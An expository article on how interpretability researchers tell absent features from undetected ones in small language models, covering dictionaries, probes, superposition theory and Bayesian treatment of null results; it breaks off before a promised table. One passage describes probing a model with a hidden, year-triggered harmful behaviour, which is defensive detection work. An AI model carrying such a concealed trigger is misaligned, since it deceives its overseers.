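# Distinguishing Absent Features from Undetected Ones in Small Language Models

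## Features and the tools used to look for them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a network as well as the text it produces. Much of their work is searching for features, which are properties of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the model represents internally. For example, a model may represent that a passage is in French or that a quotation is still open. Researchers usually study language models, which predict how a text continues. Developers often release these models in families that differ mainly in size, so researchers can run the same search on several sizes. Sometimes they find a feature in a large model but not in a smaller one, and conclude that the feature appears only in larger models.

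*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) examines the internals of five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One task was to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so a model that reliably picks "an" over "a" must already represent the noun in some form. In the 14-billion-parameter model, Hanna and Ameisen found internal units that stood for *accountant* and raised the probability of "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a" and seldom had any such units active. Hanna and Ameisen found planning units even in models that did badly, and they call the mechanism in the mid-sized models "nascent". A reader who remembers only the title could easily conclude that small models have no such mechanism, which the paper does not claim. Google DeepMind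 (2025), announcing a set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models, likewise wrote of behaviours that "only appear at scale".

Such claims matter because researchers use small models as stand-ins for large ones, on which the tools take more compute to run. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that findings in a small model may carry over to the models people care about if different networks learn the same features and mechanisms, but that the field may be wasting a good deal of effort if they don't. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers still lack clear principles for telling which findings carry over. A report that a small model lacks some feature implies that the model can't stand in for larger ones in studies of that feature. If the report is wrong, researchers may give up a test bed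 they could have used, or treat the small model as a baseline without the feature when it in fact has it.

What counts as a "small" language model depends on the comparison, but most models called small have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a model with a single layer and 512 neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Trott used Pythia models as small as 14 million parameters. Gemma 3 models range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) covers models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, so its smallest model is more than three times the size of the largest in Trott's study.

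### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates it in a series of steps called layers. The numbers it computes while processing a particular text are its activations, whereas its parameters stay the same from one text to the next. Each token's vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, so a five-token sentence gives five vectors of 512 numbers at each layer of Pythia-70M.

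The running vector goes by the name of the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. The attention block (Attn) brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is the part that contains the neurons, and it works on each token separately. Both blocks only add to the stream. On "The capital of Texas is", an attention block might bring information about Texas to the last token, and a later MLP might add a vector that favours "Austin"; the sum would then carry both.

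According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the feature is present to the degree that the activation extends along that direction. If $\phi$ is a vector of length one in that direction, the strength of the feature in an activation $h$ is the projection $\phi \cdot h$. For example, in a model with two dimensions, let $\phi = (0.6, 0.8)$. The activation $(3, 4)$ gives $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$, so the feature is strongly present. The activation $(4, -3)$ has the same length but gives $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times (-3) = 0$, so the feature is absent. The weak version of the hypothesis holds that models represent some concepts this way, and the strong version holds that they represent all concepts this way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites work that refutes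 the strong version for some models. Most of the tools below still look for single directions, so they can miss a feature that is present but represented in another way.

If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a 512-dimensional stream could hold at most 512 features. The superposition hypothesis is that models hold many more by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This works if each feature is active rarely enough that few are active at once. A more crowded example is three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only feature A is active, at strength 1, the projection along A is 1 and the projections along B and C are −0.5, so treating negative values as zero gives the correct strength for all three. When A and B are both active at strength 1, the projection along each is 0.5, half the true strength.

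Superposition would explain why single neurons are often hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found neurons with mixed responses. Superposition is therefore not the only possible explanation, but as a working assumption it motivated the most widely used tool for finding features.

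### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, without saying in advance which features they want. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

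$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry $f_i$ is a latent, and each latent has its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in activation space. The latents together form a dictionary. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) uses "latent" to distinguish what the dictionary has learned from the features the model is thought to contain. Much of the earlier literature calls both of them features. This makes claims of absence ambiguous, because "there is no feature for French" could describe either the dictionary or the model.

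Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over a large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The reconstruction error measures how far the rebuilt activation lies from the original. The sparsity penalty increases in proportion to how strongly each latent fires, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ must have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns to compensate. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead prevents this by multiplying each $f_i$ in the penalty by the length of its column.

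In the simplest case, an activation extends a distance $a$ along one latent's direction and no other latent overlaps with it. With a penalty of $\lambda f$, training then favours the value of $f$ that minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$. This is $a - \lambda/2$ if $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, and zero otherwise, so strong signals are recorded as weaker than they are by $\lambda/2$ and weak ones are not recorded at all. Real dictionaries are more complicated, but Barez and colleagues describe the same shrinkage in them. Newer designs avoid it by penalising the number of active latents rather than their strength. McDougall and colleagues do this with an encoder that leaves a latent's value unchanged above a learned threshold and sets it to zero below. The average number of latents active on one token is called L0.

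Dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on their 512-neuron model. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

The latents in a dictionary have no labels, so a researcher looks at the texts on which a latent fires most strongly, proposes a meaning, and checks it. Templeton and colleagues tested whether the concept is reliably in the text when the latent fires, and whether changing the latent changes the model's output in a fitting way. Their best-known latent fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly on similar bridges and other monuments. To score specificity for this latent and three others, they had a language model rate roughly 1,000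 activating examples of each. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent that fires on certain apostrophes. When they removed it, the score for "s" as the next token fell more than any other token's, as expected of a model that has learned to write "let's".

A search has found nothing when nobody can point to a latent, or a small group of latents, that passes such tests for the concept. Sharkey and colleagues say that most searches for a particular useful concept end this way. They do not know why, but they offer three possible explanations. The model's concepts may differ from the researcher's. The autoencoder may have been trained on too narrow a range of text. For example, dictionaries trained on ordinary documents tend to lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have them. Or the dictionary may be too small.

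A transcoder has the same two parts and the same kind of sparse list in the middle, but a different target. It takes in what an MLP receives and tries to predict what that MLP puts out. An autoencoder's latents thus describe what is in an activation, and a transcoder's describe a step of computation, which makes it easier to trace how one latent drives another in a later layer. (The crosscoder, a third member of the family, learns one dictionary for several layers or several models at once.)

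Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to look for planning latents. They counted a latent as a planning latent for *accountant* if it was active at the last word of the prompt and met one of two conditions: it directly raised the score of the planned word or a prefix of it, or the word appeared in at least five of its ten most strongly activating texts. A search under this rule can find nothing either because the dictionary contains no suitable latent or because it contains one that was inactive on the prompts tested. The finding that planning latents were "seldom active" in the smallest Qwen-3 models does not by itself distinguish between these explanations.

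### Probes

A probe starts instead with a property that the researcher has already named. To look for "this sentence is in French", the researcher collects sentences in French and other languages, runs the model on them, saves the activations at some layer, and trains a classifier to predict each sentence's label from its activation. In a linear probe, the classifier is a weighted sum, $w \cdot h + b$, with a cut-off, so $w$ is again a direction. Some researchers skip the training and take $w$ to be the difference between the average activations of two groups of texts. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used this method on a model with a hidden harmful behaviour triggered by a particular year in the prompt. The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, even though the texts used to build it contained neither the trigger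 nor the behaviour.

A probe has found something when its accuracy on sentences it was not trained on clearly beats a sensible baseline. If four sentences in five are in English, a probe that is right 80% of the time has found nothing, because always answering "English" would do as well. Barez and colleagues also call for a control task to check that the probe is not relying on a spurious pattern. Baseline accuracy is the null result, and they consider it a misuse of probing to conclude from low accuracy that the model does not encode the property.

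A successful probe shows that information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* treats probes' success at predicting attributes of a model's coming answer as evidence of planning, and finds that this success increases with model size within each of four model families, but not across families. Hanna and Ameisen object to this inference because a probe could accurately predict the future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, yet nobody would say that model was planning. The trend with size may still be real, but on their view it is a trend in what a probe can decode.

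### Interventions

To learn whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activation while the model is running and watch the output. They can remove a direction by subtracting the projection, which turns $h$ into $h - (\phi \cdot h)\,\phi$. With $\phi = (0.6, 0.8)$ as before, the activation $(2, 1)$ has a projection of 2, and removal leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose projection is zero. They can amplify a direction by adding a multiple of it, $h + \alpha\phi$. With a dictionary, they can remove a single latent by setting it to zero or amplify it by multiplying its value.

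An intervention counts as a finding when the output shifts as the proposed meaning predicts, and by more than it does for random directions. If nothing shifts, the model may not use the direction, or it may also carry the same information along other directions. Barez and colleagues give the second explanation when a removal leaves the behaviour unchanged. An intervention also requires a candidate direction, so it cannot help when neither the dictionary nor the probe has found one.

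When a model had chosen the right article, Hanna and Ameisen set its planning latents to zero, and performance fell, almost entirely on sentences that called for "an". When a model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied its planning latents by five, and performance on the "an" sentences rose sharply. Multiplying randomly chosen latents gave no such gain. The boost also worked in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that models that often fail the task do have a route from the planned noun to the article, but one too weak to decide the output.

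## What it means for a small model to lack a feature

Saying that a small model has no feature for some property X can mean four things. The model may not compute X at all. It may compute X without representing it as a single direction in its activations. It may have a direction for X that no later step uses. Or the direction may be so weak, or active so rarely, that it hardly affects the output. A good enough search would tell these cases apart.

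| Sense of absence | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|
| Not computed | Linear and non-linear probes stay at baseline in every layer, and the model does no better than chance on texts where the answer depends on X |
| No single direction | A non-linear probe recovers X on new texts, and the best linear probe falls well short of it |
| Not used | A linear probe recovers X, but neither removing nor amplifying its direction changes the output |
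| Faint | Removing the direction changes the output slightly, or only on the few texts where X occurs, and amplifying it changes the output more |

A model that has never learned to add does not compute the sum when it reads "37 + 48 =". Its activations still carry both numbers, because the tokens do, so a large enough probe could learn to do the addition itself and answer 85. The same problem arises for any property of a text, because every such property is a function of the tokens. "The model does not compute X" therefore has a clear meaning only once researchers limit what the probe may do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, builds such a limit into its definitions, under which a feature is recoverable only by a stated class of decoders, such as linear maps, and only to within a stated error.

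Their simplest example has two features in one dimension, and it shows how a model can hold a property that no linear readout recovers well. One way to arrange this is $h = f_1 - f_2$, where both features are rarely active and never negative. When only one of them is active, the sign of $h$ shows which, so $\text{ReLU}(h)$ returns $f_1$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ returns $f_2$. Errors arise only when both are active, and they become negligible as the features become rarer. A linear decoder does much worse. Half of the variance in $h$ comes from $f_2$, so the best linear estimate of $f_1$ explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. The later layers of a language model contain non-linear steps and could read $f_1$ correctly, in which case a linear probe would understate what the model has. (A feature that spreads over several dimensions, like a position on a circle, causes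 similar trouble for a search that looks for single directions.)

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) gives a clear example of something present but unused. The study trained a two-layer transformer (the standard architecture of language models) to complete patterns from its context. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, and the first-layer heads have a direct route to the output through the residual stream. This route helped early in training, but by the end, cutting it lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. The experiment left the heads' input to the second layer intact, so it showed that the direct route was unused, not that the heads were useless. An experiment that removes a feature direction needs the same care about which route it cuts.

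Whether a model "lacks" an unused feature is partly a matter of definition. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) defines a feature as a learned component that varies with an input property and can influence later computation. A direction that no later computation uses is not a feature by this definition, but it would be if the term covered anything the model represents internally. The choice matters in practice because a model with an unused direction for French could be used to study how models represent French, but not how they act on it.

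A feature can be faint because its effect is small wherever it occurs or because it seldom occurs. The planning latents that Hanna and Ameisen found in mid-sized Qwen-3 models seem to be the first kind, since amplifying them improved the choice of article. For the second kind, suppose a feature is active on one token in a million and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss then rises by only 0.000002, which would be easy to overlook even though the feature matters a good deal when it is active. To detect such a feature, researchers have to measure its effect on the tokens where it is active.

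Shi and colleagues grade positive claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation, and the higher levels need stronger evidence. The order of difficulty reverses for claims of absence. If a model does not compute X, it also does not use X, but a model that does not use X may still have a good direction for it. "Not computed" is therefore the most informative of the four claims and the hardest to establish, yet most readers will take "the small model lacks this feature" to mean "not computed".

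### How a toy model allocates its capacity

Theory gives some reason to expect small models to lack some features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) provisionally defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Under this definition, a smaller network may lack a feature because it has no room for it.

Their toy model takes in $n$ features, compresses them into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to restore them:

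$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each feature $x_i$ is active with probability $p$, at a strength between 0 and 1, and is otherwise zero. The column $W_i$ is the direction that the model gives to feature $i$. Its length is close to 1 if the model represents the feature and close to 0 if it does not. The loss is the squared error on each feature times that feature's importance, $I_i$. Without the ReLU, training amounts to minimising

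$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum penalizes leaving features out, and the second penalizes interference, which arises when two directions are not perpendicular.

With two features and one dimension, $W$ is a pair of numbers. Let the importances be 1 and 0.5. Representing only the more important feature, with $W = (1, 0)$, gives a loss of 0.5. Representing only the other gives a loss of 1. Representing both, with $W = (1, -1)$, makes the first sum zero but gives a loss of 1.5 from interference. The first option has the lowest loss, so the model does not represent the less important feature. Larger linear models likewise represent only the $m$ most important features.

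The ReLU changes this, because with $W = (1, -1)$ an active feature pushes the other one's output below zero, and the ReLU sets it back to zero. Interference now does harm only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. Working through the averages, the shared arrangement costs $(I_1 + I_2)\,p^2/6$. Dropping the second feature, and always guessing its average value, costs $I_2\,(p/3 - p^2/4)$. With $I_1 = 1$, and as long as the second feature is the less important one, dropping it is the better of the two arrangements when

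$$I_2 < \frac{2p}{4 - 5p}$$

If each feature is active on 30% of inputs, the model does better to drop the second unless its importance is at least 0.24. If each is active on 1% of inputs, that threshold is about 0.005. So a model can drop a feature because it is too unimportant, or because the features are active so often that they would interfere with each other too much.

Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the model represented the two most important ones, each in its own dimension, and left out the other three. When each feature was inactive on 80% of inputs, the model represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

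All the features in these experiments are equally dense, and density matters there because dense features interfere with each other. The experiments don't show whether a model would represent a rare feature over a common one. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) varied feature frequency within a similar toy model and found that more frequent features were more likely to get a direction. A rare feature causes little interference, but leaving it out also adds little to the loss.

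Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, put this trade-off in terms of capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and two features that point in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so the model has a limited amount to divide among features. At the lowest loss, giving slightly more capacity to any feature that shares dimensions would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature gets no capacity if giving it even a little would reduce the loss by less than giving the same amount to another feature.

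For a toy model that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Scherlis and colleagues solve for the thresholds exactly. The table below applies their formulas to six features in three dimensions. Five features have an importance of 1 and the sixth has an importance of $V$. (The formulas depend on kurtosis, a measure of how far a variable's variation comes from rare, large values. It is $9/(5p)$ if an active feature's strength is uniformly distributed around zero.)

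| Inputs on which each feature is active | The sixth feature gets no capacity if $V$ is below | It gets a whole dimension if $V$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.018 | 2.5 |

When features are active on 60% or more of inputs, each one gets either a whole dimension or nothing. As features become sparser, they share dimensions over a wider range of importance. When features are active on 10% of inputs, the sixth feature gets nothing if its importance is below 0.40 in a model with one dimension, 0.18 in a model with three, or 0.12 in a model with five. With an importance of 0.3, it would be missing from the narrowest model and present in the other two, which is the pattern researchers report when a feature "appears with scale".

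It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. The toy features are independent of one another and the researchers chose them in advance, whereas nobody has a list of the features a language model could use or knows how important each one is. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The toy models make it plausible that a small model lacks some features completely, but they don't show which ones.

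### Skills learned in order of frequency

A more specific prediction comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in discrete units, called quanta, and that a model has either learned a quantum or has not. Some quanta help with more predictions than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. If each takes about $C$ parameters, a model with $N$ parameters learns roughly the first $N/C$ quanta and none of the rest. The model also assumes that the $k$-th quantum helps on a share of predictions

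$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The loss above its floor then falls in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, the smooth power law that researchers observe when they train larger models.

On this account, a small model lacks the rarer skills entirely. The formula implies that a model with ten times the parameters learns ten times as many quanta, and that the rarest of these is $10^{\alpha+1}$ times less frequent than the smaller model's rarest. Michaud and colleagues measured $\alpha$ at about 0.083 for Pythia models, so a tenfold increase in size should add skills up to about 12 times rarer.

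They tested the idea on an artificial task with known answers. Each input named one of 500 subtasks and contained 100 random bits. The network had to say whether three particular bits, different for each subtask, included an odd number of ones. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. Networks with between 10 and 500 neurons learned more subtasks as they grew, roughly in order of frequency. Networks learned each subtask only above a rough threshold size, while the average loss fell smoothly as size increased. The order was noisier across network sizes than across amounts of data, possibly because the random starting weights affected which subtasks a network learned. If so, two small networks of the same size could lack different skills.

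Language models fit the picture less well. When Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes, a few tokens showed one sudden drop, but most improved at several sizes. Predicting those tokens may take many quanta, each learned at a different model size. But improvement would also be gradual if learning were not discrete at all, and they call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption. Even the sudden drops could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

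Other work questions the order of learning. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model treats skills as independent, and that the quanta researchers extract from real models often do not correspond to interpretable skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. In its survey of rival accounts, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* describes some skills as building on others. If they do, a small model could lack a fairly common skill because it lacks a prerequisite.

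Training data also limits what a model can learn. In the version of the model that *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses, a skill that takes $T_k$ relevant examples to learn and comes up with frequency $p_k$ per token needs at least $T_k/p_k$ training tokens. A skill that takes 1,000 examples and comes up once in ten million tokens needs ten billion tokens, and a model trained on fewer would lack it at any size. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that repeating the same text does not supply new rare skills, so parameters and unique data jointly limit what a model learns. If a small model and a large one had different training data, the small one may therefore lack a feature because of its data rather than its size. The Pythia models all saw about 300 billion tokens of the same collection, so comparisons among them at least keep the amount and source of data fixed.

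The quantization model gives a reason to expect small models to lack some features, especially those for things that are rare in the training text. But its quanta are skills, and a skill may draw on several features. A model that can't perform a skill may lack only one of the features it needs, so a failed task is only indirect evidence about any one feature.

### Dropped features and crowded features

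Both accounts so far have a cut-off, and the model lacks any features or skills past it. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, call the regime with such a cut-off weak superposition. In strong superposition there is no cut-off, because every feature has a direction. These directions overlap more in a narrower model.

They produced both regimes in a toy model much like that of Elhage and colleagues, by changing a training setting called weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. With positive weight decay, the model represented the most frequent features and dropped the others, and its loss closely matched the total frequency of the features it had dropped. When the researchers reversed the setting so that it pulled each feature's vector towards length 1, nearly all features kept a direction. The loss then came mainly from interference. There is a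 geometric minimum to that interference. If $n$ vectors of length one share $m$ dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap of

$$|W_i \cdot W_j| \geq \sqrt{\frac{n - m}{m(n - 1)}}$$

which is close to $1/\sqrt{m}$ when $n$ is much larger than $m$. The typical squared overlap is then about $1/m$, so doubling the width halves it. Under strong superposition the loss fell in proportion to $1/m$ as well, for a wide range of feature frequencies.

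The more frequent features had vectors longer than 1 and came close to the minimum overlap. Liu and colleagues call these strongly represented, and there were about $m^2/2$ of them. The rest were weakly represented, with shorter vectors and larger overlaps on average.

Under strong superposition, whether a search finds a feature can depend on the detection threshold. Suppose that 50 other features are active at strength 1 and that their squared overlaps with the direction of interest average $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. If their contributions are independent, the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{50/m}$, which is 0.31 at a width of 512 and 0.11 at 4,096. A feature active at strength 0.5 is then 1.6 standard deviations above zero in the narrow model and 4.5 in the wide one. A search that requires 3 standard deviations would miss the feature in the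 narrow model and find it in the wide one. The feature would appear to emerge at a width of 1,800, or at 3,200 if the search required 4 standard deviations. Yet it has a direction at every width, so "absent below 1,800" would describe only what the search can detect. In a model like this, it makes more sense to ask how strongly the model represents the feature relative to the noise than whether the feature is there.

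The evidence that real language models are in strong superposition comes from four families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues examined the language model head, the final matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. The width-dependent part of the loss fell as $1/m^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, compared with 1 in the toy model.

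This is good evidence about tokens but much weaker evidence about more abstract features. A vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and $m^2/2$ is about 131,000 at a width of 512, so even a narrow model has room to represent every token strongly. Researchers have no such count for the features in the middle layers. If there were 34 million, the size of the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model would need a width of more than 8,000 to represent them all strongly by the same rule. Narrower models would have to represent many of them weakly or drop them.

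Guo and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2025 paper, later found that width alone can move a toy model from one regime to the other. They used 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on an average input. In narrow models the features split into two groups, one with sizeable vectors and one with vectors close to zero, even though nothing distinguished the features in advance. As width increased, the first group grew until it included every feature. The width at which this happens grows as

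$$m^* \sim E \log \frac{n}{E}$$

where $E$ is the average number of active features, and unequal frequencies push it higher. The formula leaves out a constant factor of order one. As a rough illustration, a million features with 100 active at once give a value of about 920, which lies between the widths of Pythia-70M (512) and Pythia-410M (1,024). The true numbers of features are unknown, so theory does not settle whether a small language model drops its less useful features or merely crowds them.

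Other capacity results are just as sensitive to how many features are active together. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) calculates that a layer of width $m$ with $k$ features active at once can hold up to about $e^{m/2k}$ reliably recoverable features. With 20 active, that is roughly 360,000 features at width 512, and doubling the width squares the number. With 100 active, the exponent at width 512 is only 2.6, which is too small for the formula to apply, since it assumes far more features in total than are active at once. Training may also put fewer features in a layer than the formula allows, and a layer may be able to hold more features than the network can compute. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

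### When a model is provably too small

The strongest evidence that a feature is absent is a proof that no model of a given size could compute the property, because such a proof doesn't depend on searching for the feature. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, give one for a simple copying task. For each token in a sequence, the model must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the same token and output the token that followed it. After "A B C A", the output at the last position is B. If the token has not occurred before, the model must report that. Induction heads are the attention heads that do this copying in language models.

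Let $H$ be the number of attention heads, $m$ the width, $B$ the number of bits with which the model stores each number, and $T$ the length of the input. The theorem states that any one-layer transformer that solves the task for inputs of length $T$ must satisfy

$$H m B = \Omega(T)$$

The product must be at least some constant times $T$. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed width are enough, and only the number of bits has to grow, in proportion to $\log T$. The gap is therefore exponential.

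The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number that picks out one of them. Alice may send Bob one message, after which he must name that bit. Because she does not know which bit he needs, she has to send at least $k$ bits. They build the transformer's input together, with Alice's bits in the even positions and Bob's symbols in the odd ones. Bob writes a question mark before the bit he wants and zeros before the others, and the input ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the input is "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?". The token after the first question mark is 0, so a model that solves the induction task outputs 0 at the final question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

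In a single layer, each token's contribution to attention depends only on that token and its position. The output of a head is a weighted average, which splits into a part that depends on Alice's tokens and a part that depends on Bob's. Alice can add up her part and send the totals, which take about $mB$ bits per head, or $C \cdot HmB$ bits for all heads, where $C$ is a constant. Bob adds his own part and reads off the answer. Since the message must contain at least $k$ bits, and the input has $T = 2k + 1$ tokens,

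$$H m B \geq \frac{T - 1}{2C}$$

The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can store the identity of the previous token in each token's vector. A vector in the second layer may then depend on both Alice's and Bob's symbols, so the sum no longer splits between them.

The theorem makes few assumptions about the architecture. It allows any functions of a single token and its position to prepare tokens for attention, and any function to turn each position's result into an output, so even an enormous MLP after the attention block would not help. The alphabet needs only three symbols. However, the theorem covers only models that are right on every input of length $T$, not a model that is right 95% of the time. A one-layer model may also learn shortcuts. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, first-layer heads reduced the loss early in training, perhaps through simple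 associations between tokens.

The bound is also weak at realistic sizes. A one-layer model with 8 heads, a width of 512 and 16-bit numbers has $HmB = 65{,}536$. The constant $C$ in the proof is at least 3, because Alice sends her totals with three times the model's precision. The inequality therefore rules out nothing until the input is longer than about 390,000 tokens, so the theorem doesn't exclude a perfect solution by such a model with a context of 2,048 tokens. Even if a solution exists, training may fail to find it. According to Sanford and colleagues, Bietti and colleagues (2023) had difficulty training one-layer transformers on a version of the task that two-layer transformers could learn. That is evidence only about training, and someone else might have succeeded.

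Similar results exist for other tasks. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that a one-layer transformer whose size grows more slowly than its input cannot recognise Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) cites a result that a single layer with a single head would need to be exponentially wider than a two-layer model to act as an induction head. *Olmo Hybrid* extends the quantization model to allow for skills that an architecture cannot express. A model with that architecture would lack those skills however often they came up in training.

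These proofs show that a model cannot compute a certain function from inputs to outputs, so they establish absence in the "not computed" sense, but only for the exact function. A one-layer model may still have features that correlate with the right answer, and a probe may find them. The proofs also depend on the number of layers, and the small models in most comparisons have several. For deeper transformers, the bounds Sanford and colleagues describe concern chains of many such look-ups and rest on an unproved conjecture about parallel computation.

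## Why a failed search says less than a successful one

Proofs of absence exist only for a few exactly defined tasks. For most features, researchers have only a search that came back empty, and this is usually weaker evidence than a search that succeeded. The usual argument for the difference begins with what the two claims cover. Let $R(\ell, t, e, x)$ mean that the model represents the feature in layer $\ell$, at token position $t$, in encoding $e$ (a single direction, say, or a circle) and on input $x$. The feature is present if

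$$\exists\, \ell, t, e, x : R(\ell, t, e, x)$$

and absent if

$$\forall\, \ell, t, e, x : \neg R(\ell, t, e, x)$$

One good example is enough to show that a model has a feature, but showing that it lacks one means ruling out examples in every layer, position, encoding and input.

No search covers every place a feature could be. Training a dictionary on the third layer of Pythia-70M examines only one of the model's six layers. The residual stream carries much of its content forward, so the results partly apply to later layers, but this search can't find a feature that the model first computes in layer 5. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for planning latents likewise excluded any latent that was active only before the last word of the prompt.

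Tools also miss some of the features in the places they do cover, so a search can fail even when the feature is present. The more often a tool misses features that are present, the weaker a failed search is as evidence that the feature is absent. This miss rate is one minus the detection rate.

How much a failed search shows depends more on its detection rate than on the logic of the argument. One glance can establish that there is no elephant in a room, even though the claim covers every part of the room, because anyone who looked would see an elephant. Since John Locke, textbooks have treated the step from "nobody has found it" to "it isn't there" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that some of these arguments are legitimate and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Hahn and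 Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, attribute the weakness to the content of those examples, since people widely accept arguments with the same structure elsewhere. On this view, distrust of claims that a language model lacks a feature needs an empirical premise, that searches inside these models often miss features that are there.

### What a null result does to the probability

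Bayes' rule shows how much the detection rate matters. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the feature is present. Let $d$ be the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the probability that the search reports the feature when it is absent. Then

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{find}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}$$

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{\pi (1 - d)}{\pi (1 - d) + (1 - \pi)(1 - f)}$$

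With $\pi = 0.5$, $d = 0.6$ and $f = 0.05$, a find raises the probability that the feature is present from 0.5 to $0.30/0.325$, or about 0.92. A null lowers it only to $0.20/0.675$, or about 0.30. The table keeps the same prior and false positive rate and varies the detection rate.

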